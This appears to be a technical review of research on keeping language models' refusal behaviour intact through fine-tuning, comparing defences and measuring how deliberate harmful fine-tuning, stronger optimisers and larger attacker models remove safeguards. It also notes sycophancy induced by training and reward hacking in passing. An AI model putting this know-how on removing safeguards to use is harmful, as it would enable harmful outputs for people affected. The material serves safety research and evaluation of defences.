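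With this defence, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning. In a larger test of WildGuard, a separate model classified 9.2% of replies as unsafe before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the defence.

Despite the name "Fisher-weighted", the weights in F̂ are the average squared activation along each direction, whereas Fisher information depends on the gradient of the output probabilities. The weights therefore don't measure sensitivity, and a large activation that hardly affects the output would get a large weight. The results may support keeping activations on safety prompts close to their original values, but they don't show that stiff directions need special protection. Hossain and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the new task, so the defence's effect on it is unknown.

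### Repairing the model afterwards

Bach and colleagues fine-tune the model normally and then apply the repair step H⁻¹g, which raises the loss on harmful text while limiting damage to the new task. They argue that a small step is enough because the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its shape during fine-tuning. To test this, they varied the weights of Llama-3.1-8B along two directions on a 20 by 20 grid and compared the curvature before and after fine-tuning. The curvature differed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20.4% for general text. In another comparison, which used LoRA, the differences were 12.8% and 72.0%.

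The surfaces show how the loss on harmful text changes, but not whether the model refuses. After LoRA training on Dolly, the losses on harmful examples still correlated almost perfectly with their original values, but the share of harmful replies had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%.

The repair brought the rate of harmful replies back to 3.0%, while loss on the Dolly task rose only from 1.2 to 1.3, below the 1.9 before fine-tuning. The repair was less complete after full fine-tuning, reducing the rate from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2-7B.

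The best evidence that curvature matters comes from a comparison with methods that use gradients alone. One of these raised the loss on harmful text to 17.9, compared with 15.5 for the repair, but the model still gave harmful replies 23.8% of the time. Making harmful text less likely is evidently not enough to stop a model from producing it.

However, Bach and colleagues didn't compare their repair with ordinary safety training. The repair uses about 300 harmful prompts, while the correction in *Safety at One Shot* needed a single safety example.

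The table compares the four defences. Where a cell gives two figures, the first is for fine-tuning without the defence and the second is with it. The AsFT figures are averages over four models trained on AG News with 10% harmful examples.

| Defence | Directions | Fixed or updated | Models | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Alignment direction free, all others penalised | Fixed | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Harmful replies 43.1%, 7.6% | Accuracy 88.3%, 87.8% |
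| LoX | Leading alignment directions enlarged | Fixed before training | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Harmful requests answered 52%, 7% (Llama-2, Dolly) | Maths accuracy 37.1%, 36.5% (Llama-2) |
| Fisher-weighted penalty | 32 activation directions per layer | Directions fixed, weights updated | Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard, WildGuard | Refusals 0%, 75% (Granite Guardian) | Not reported |
| Curvature-aware repair | Harmful-text gradient adjusted for curvature | Recomputed in each of three rounds | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful replies 25.5%, 3.0% (Llama-3.1) | Task loss 1.2, 1.3 (Llama-3.1) |

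### Whether fixed directions last

According to the curvature theory of Springer and colleagues, a fine-tuning path can bend into sensitive directions that it avoided at first. A constraint applied throughout training can prevent this, but it can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate.

Suppose refusal depends on two weights, a and b, through s = a + 0.01b², and the KL divergence on harmful prompts is 50s². At the start, both weights are zero and the divergence is sensitive only to a, so the developer freezes a. Fine-tuning then raises b steadily, so b = t at time t. The divergence grows as 0.005t⁴, from 0.005 at t = 1 to 1.28 at t = 4. Letting a fall to −0.01b² would have kept refusal unchanged, but freezing a prevents this correction.

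The experiments don't settle whether this happens in language models. AsFT still worked when Yang and colleagues increased the data from 500 to 2,500 examples, or from about 600 updates to 3,100. But longer training didn't make the unprotected model more harmful either, so the test was easy. When Wang and colleagues used about 7,500 updates, AsFT failed in two models and succeeded in two, so training length alone can't explain the failures. The results for LoX fit the prediction, but the loss of a fixed safety margin would explain them equally well. A direct test would be to train the same model with fixed directions and with directions recomputed every few hundred steps, then compare refusal as training continues.

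### Mixing in safety data and penalising KL divergence

A developer can avoid choosing directions by adding a penalty for changing the model's output on safety prompts:

L = L_task + β KL(p_old‖p_new)

For a small weight change δ, the penalty is about ½βδᵀFδ, where F is the safety Fisher, so it most strongly restrains changes along stiff safety directions. The developer doesn't have to find these directions. Because the developer computes the actual divergence throughout training, the penalty also adapts if they rotate. In the example with a and b, the penalty would push a towards −0.01b².

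Mixing safety examples into the training data is closely related to minimising the KL divergence between the old model and the new one. This divergence equals a constant minus the average log-probability, under the new model, of answers drawn from the old model. Minimising it is therefore the same, on average, as training on the old model's own answers.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) mixed 10% safety data, generated by each model itself, into the fine-tuning data. Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to 6.3% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over five harmless tasks, and to 5.9% when its own unedited answers were included. The rate fell to 0.6% when the researchers also filtered the prompts and replaced the model's unsafe answers with safe ones. Most of the benefit in this model therefore came from new safety training rather than from preserving the old behaviour.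 The protection lasted for 7,000 steps, longer than most tests of the geometric methods. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point, though Mistral lost nine points on one task.

The quality of the safety data matters a lot. Mixing in public data from BeaverTails instead raised Llama-3's average rate to 31.6%. Increasing the share of the model's corrected data from 10% to 30% also made Llama-3 less safe.

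On harmless tasks, mixing in safety data works about as well as LoX. In Perin and colleagues' experiments, adding 2.5% safety data gave attack success rates of 0% after fine-tuning on Dolly, 4% on Alpaca and 0% on maths, compared with 7%, 9% and 0% for LoX. LoX has the advantage that it still helps when someone else controls the fine-tuning. AsFT did better than mixing when the data contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, Yang and colleagues measured 16.8% harmful replies for mixing and 4.0% for AsFT. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain KL penalty on the training data came close to AsFT. The penalty gave 37% unsafe replies on one benchmark and 35% on another, compared with 31% and 44% for AsFT.

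The advantage of geometric methods is hard to establish when the fine-tuning data is harmless, because unprotected models often lost little safety. In Wang and colleagues' AG News test without harmful data, unsafe replies fell from 1.6% to 1.3% with no defence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA training on harmless data raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%, and SaLoRA raised it further to 99%.

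There is less evidence on behaviours other than refusal. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven methods for stopping bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training task. When Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, a KL penalty on about 300 examples of good behaviour gave one of the best trade-offs, while mixing the same examples into the training data slightly worsened general alignment.

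They also trained a small Gemma model on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became more sycophantic and confirmed wrong answers too. The best result came from removing the part of each training gradient that lay along the gradient for correcting users, though the six runs varied widely. This method recomputes the gradient for correcting users as training proceeds, so its success is weak evidence for updating protected directions during training.

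A KL penalty protects the model only while the developer keeps applying it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that emergent misalignment returns after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

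## Resistance to deliberate removal of safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the training data, the length of training and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and can do so after studying the defence. They don't have to apply the developer's KL penalty or protected subspace. How well a safeguard resists tampering depends on how much effort someone with this freedom needs to remove it.

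If a safeguard depends on a few steep directions, a short move should undo it. Along a direction with Fisher eigenvalue λ, reaching a KL divergence of D on harmful prompts takes a step of length

r = √(2D/λ)

For D = 0.5, the step has length 1 if λ is 1, and 0.1 if λ is 100.

Concentration matters here, though it made no difference for random updates, because someone who trains deliberately can follow the steepest direction. If one direction holds a total sensitivity of 100, a step of length 0.1 is enough to remove the safeguard. If 100 directions share that total equally, the shortest sufficient step has length 1. Spreading a safeguard equally over k directions therefore multiplies the distance needed to remove it by √k.

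### How curvature limits the speed of training

Training time depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the distance to cover. Suppose the attacker's loss along some direction is ½λe², where λ is the curvature and e is the distance still to go. The slope is λe, so a gradient step of size η multiplies e by 1 − ηλ, as in the linear models that Mao and colleagues studied. If ηλ is greater than 2, e grows in magnitude, so the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others. With η = 1/λ_max, the remaining distance along the flattest direction is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. That distance halves in about seven steps when κ = 10 and in about 693 when κ = 1,000.

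A defender could therefore try to release a model on which harmful training is ill-conditioned. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on features the defender has chosen. If θ is the feature matrix and K is the correlation matrix of the task's inputs, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is θᵀKθ.

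Suppose K is diag(100, 1) for the harmful task and diag(1, 100) for a harmless one, so both condition numbers start at 100. Choosing θ = diag(10, 1) raises the harmful task's condition number to 10,000 and lowers the harmless task's to 1. But if K is diag(100, 1) for both tasks, no θ can slow one task without slowing the other.

The experiments used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. On house-price data, the method made the condition number of the "harmful" task 19 times larger and that of the other task 19 times smaller. The effect was weaker in image classifiers. In one, the "harmful" condition number became only 2.4 times larger, and accuracy on the original task fell from 68% to 62%. Language models are probably harder still, because harmful and harmless texts share grammar and vocabulary. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and maths updates overlapped more than any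 other pair they compared.

### Why a large condition number isn't enough

The factor 1 − 1/κ describes only the slowest direction. With curvatures of 1 and 0.001 and a step size of 1, the error in the steep direction vanishes after one step, while the error in the flat direction takes 693 steps to halve. If refusal depends only on the steep direction, the attack succeeds after one step, however large κ is. Bad conditioning protects a behaviour only if changing it requires movement along flat directions, so it is a poor defence for refusal if refusal lies along a few steep ones.

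Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the usual formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so training can be much faster than it suggests. They argue that the harmful gradients must also be small near the released weights, and their method, BECON, trains the model for both properties.

The first test of BECON used fine-tuning data that was one-fifth harmful. After this fine-tuning, a version of Llama-2-7B with ordinary safety training gave harmful replies to 23.9% of malicious requests. BECON's conditioning term alone reduced this to 20.1%, its small-gradient term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. The evidence about conditioning is indirect, because BECON estimates it by comparing the largest and smallest gradients among a few groups of harmful examples, which can't reveal the extremes of a spectrum with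 billions of directions.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the model on harmful data alone, for up to 20 times as long as the shortest attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for BECON and two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise.

| Length of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
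| 20 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. At four times the shortest fine-tuning length, BECON already did worse than RepNoise.

An attacker can weaken the defence further by choosing a better optimiser. The factor 1 − 1/κ applies to plain gradient descent with a constant step size. Adding a suitable form of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the training time grow with roughly √κ instead of κ. When κ is 1,000, √κ is about 32. Dividing each part of the gradient by the exact curvature in that direction would remove the effect of conditioning altogether, but only approximations are practical for billions of weights.

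Small gradients are also a limited obstacle. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so making every harmful gradient a hundred times smaller would hardly slow training.

### Forcing the steps to be tiny

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, take the opposite approach to BECON, which keeps gradients small. They note that a flat loss allows larger steps, so they make the steepest directions far steeper. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges the leading singular values of a few weight matrices and compensates elsewhere to keep the model's output unchanged.

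A model with two weights, a = b = 1, and output abx illustrates the idea. Changing the weights to a = 1,000 and b = 0.001 leaves the output the same but makes the curvature of a squared-error loss along b a million times larger. The largest stable training step is then a million times smaller, and storing weights with limited precision may round such steps away. Critics of sloppy models objected that the sensitivity spectrum depends on the choice of parameters, and SpecDef uses this dependence as a defence.

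The researchers tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been made to forget hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model relearned the material in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. With a strong enough version of SpecDef, training broke the model at every step size tested. Three optimisers that estimate curvature or adapt to the shape of the loss also failed to overcome the defence. However, a weak version could speed up training, because it made the gradients larger while the steps remained stable.

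SpecDef has two serious drawbacks. It blocks harmless fine-tuning too, which is one of the main reasons for releasing weights, and it fails against an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that slow training through curvature. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, making the defence a hundred times stronger only increased the size of the attacker's model from about four times that of the defended model to ten times. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidents and reward hacking, but not for security against determined attackers.

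### What tamper-resistant training does to the loss

Most tamper-resistant training doesn't target the condition number. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 defences and sorts them by what their training objectives protect.

The largest group trains a model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change slightly. In the version for weights, the training minimises the worst safety loss within some radius ρ of the current weights. If the model already refuses well, the worst case for a small radius is

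max ½δᵀFδ = ½λ₁ρ²

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher. This training therefore works directly against the steepest direction. But it offers no guarantee beyond ρ, and an attacker can keep going. LoX, which enlarges the leading alignment directions, belongs to the same group.

RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise, which leaves less useful structure for harmful fine-tuning to build on. Other defences, including TAR and Booster, simulate an attack during safety training. They take one or more harmful training steps, then adjust the original weights so that the model still resists after those steps. This shapes the loss along the simulated path, but a real attack can take a different path or continue for more steps.

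Some defences don't try to stop the harmful training at all and aim to ruin the model for anyone who attempts it. SEAM, for example, trains the harmful gradient g_h and the gradient g_c of the loss on ordinary tasks to point in opposing directions. A harmful step −ηg_h changes the ordinary loss by about

−η g_h·g_c

which is positive when the dot product is negative, so the model becomes less capable as it becomes more harmful. In effect, SEAM deliberately reduces the specificity of the safeguard. If a model's safeguards depended on directions that affected nothing else, an attacker could remove them and keep a fully capable model.

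### Longer and stronger attacks

To test whether the protection lasts, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of these defences to four chat models. They trained each defended model on harmful data at three step sizes and measured its harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average.

Harmfulness rose in every run, but the smallest increase was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. At the largest step size, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. In most runs, harmfulness also rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't cause much delay.

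One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with an average score of 0.425 on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. On Qwen3-8B, VAA's harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly chance level, so an attacker would gain little from the resulting model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't test some types of defence, such as RepNoise and similar methods.

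In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, several forms of harmful fine-tuning and changes to the activations. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that most damaged refusal without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by more than a tenth. The worst attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 in every model, again on a scale from 0 to 1. In early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores were about as high as for models with 8 billion.

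The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. A defence called CRL barely changed the worst-case score, which was 0.87 instead of 0.88. It did reduce the average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may help against accidental loss of safeguards.

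The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. One of these was SDD, which is supposed to make harmful training damage the model's general ability. Attacks counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, so attackers could evidently make a model defended with SDD harmful while keeping most of its general ability.

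A defence can look much better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against an attack that used little harmful data and few steps, and it then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the defences in that comparison kept the score below 0.82.

This may explain why developers and outside testers reach such different conclusions. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defence resisted several hundred steps.

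### Refusal and missing knowledge

TamperBench tested all its models for refusal. A model that refuses may already be able to write the harmful answer, so an attacker may only have to change which reply it gives. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker also has to teach it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) draws a similar distinction between preserving refusal and preventing a model from acquiring a capability later.

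Restoring removed knowledge should also differ geometrically from undoing refusal. A few examples of compliance can weaken refusal on many subjects at once, because those refusals share directions. But learning one fact about a virus does little to help a model learn another. An attacker who wants to restore a thousand unrelated facts has to move the weights along many directions, some of them probably flat, and needs data that contains those facts.

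The most direct way to create this kind of ignorance is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining.

An outside test by Rosati and colleagues was less favourable but supports the ranking. A filtered model relearned hazardous biology in 126 steps at the largest step size they tried. Models with other earlier defences took 20 to 66 steps, and undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 10. The filtered model started from a different base model, so the comparison isn't exact.

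Before the attack, the filtered model scored 41% on the biology test, while the models with other defences scored between 20% and 34%. The filtered model was still the slowest to relearn. Many of the other defences used unlearning, which can hide knowledge without removing it from the weights, so a low score at release is weak evidence of how much an attacker can recover.

Training can also make missing knowledge harder to acquire. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and periodically trained the model to assign such text a lower probability. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the data they kept, though this trade-off improved with model size.

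BECON's training terms also slowed relearning after unlearning. In a short attack, accuracy on a biosecurity test rose to 51% without these terms but stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, with them. Given BECON's results against longer attacks on refusal, its resistance to relearning needs to be tested against longer attacks too.

Filtering training data has limits. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and that it doesn't make refusal or the avoidance of toxic language more durable. One attempt to filter the training data for OpenAI's open-weight models was ineffective. A model trained on filtered data can also use dangerous information in its prompt, such as a scientific paper. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good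 training data.

Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that edits to activation directions, as well as training, have defeated unlearning defences.

### Could refusal be spread out?

One way to make refusal more durable would be to give it some of the structure of missing knowledge. Suppose a model refuses requests on k harmful subjects, and the gradient of its refusal log-odds has the same length s for each subject. If all the gradients point the same way, a step of length b/s lowers every log-odds by b. If they are all at right angles, the shortest step that does so has length

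√k · b/s

With 100 subjects, the attacker has to move the weights ten times as far. More importantly, training on one subject would leave the refusals on the other 99 intact, so the attacker would need data on all 100.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) proposes a method with a similar aim. The method disables the neurons that contribute most to refusal and trains the rest of the network to refuse without them. It also switches off other neurons at random, so that refusal doesn't become concentrated in another small group. This should make it harder for someone to remove refusal by deleting particular neurons.

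However, refusal can be spread over many neurons and still depend on only a few weight directions. Moving the weights along a single direction can change every neuron in the network slightly, and gradient descent makes such combined changes automatically. If all refusals still respond to the same combined change, fine-tuning could remove them together, no matter how many neurons are involved.

No method appears to have been shown both to spread refusal over many weight directions and to make it last under long attacks. A convincing demonstration would compare the safety Fisher's spectrum before and after the method's training, using varied harmful prompts and refusals. It would also show that harmful training on one subject leaves refusals on other subjects intact.

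Safety training works on requests that developers never thought of because refusals on different subjects share directions, but this sharing also lets an attack on a few subjects spread to the rest. Making refusals fully independent could limit that spread, but the model would then need separate safety training for every kind of harm and might answer any harmful request that its developers had failed to anticipate.
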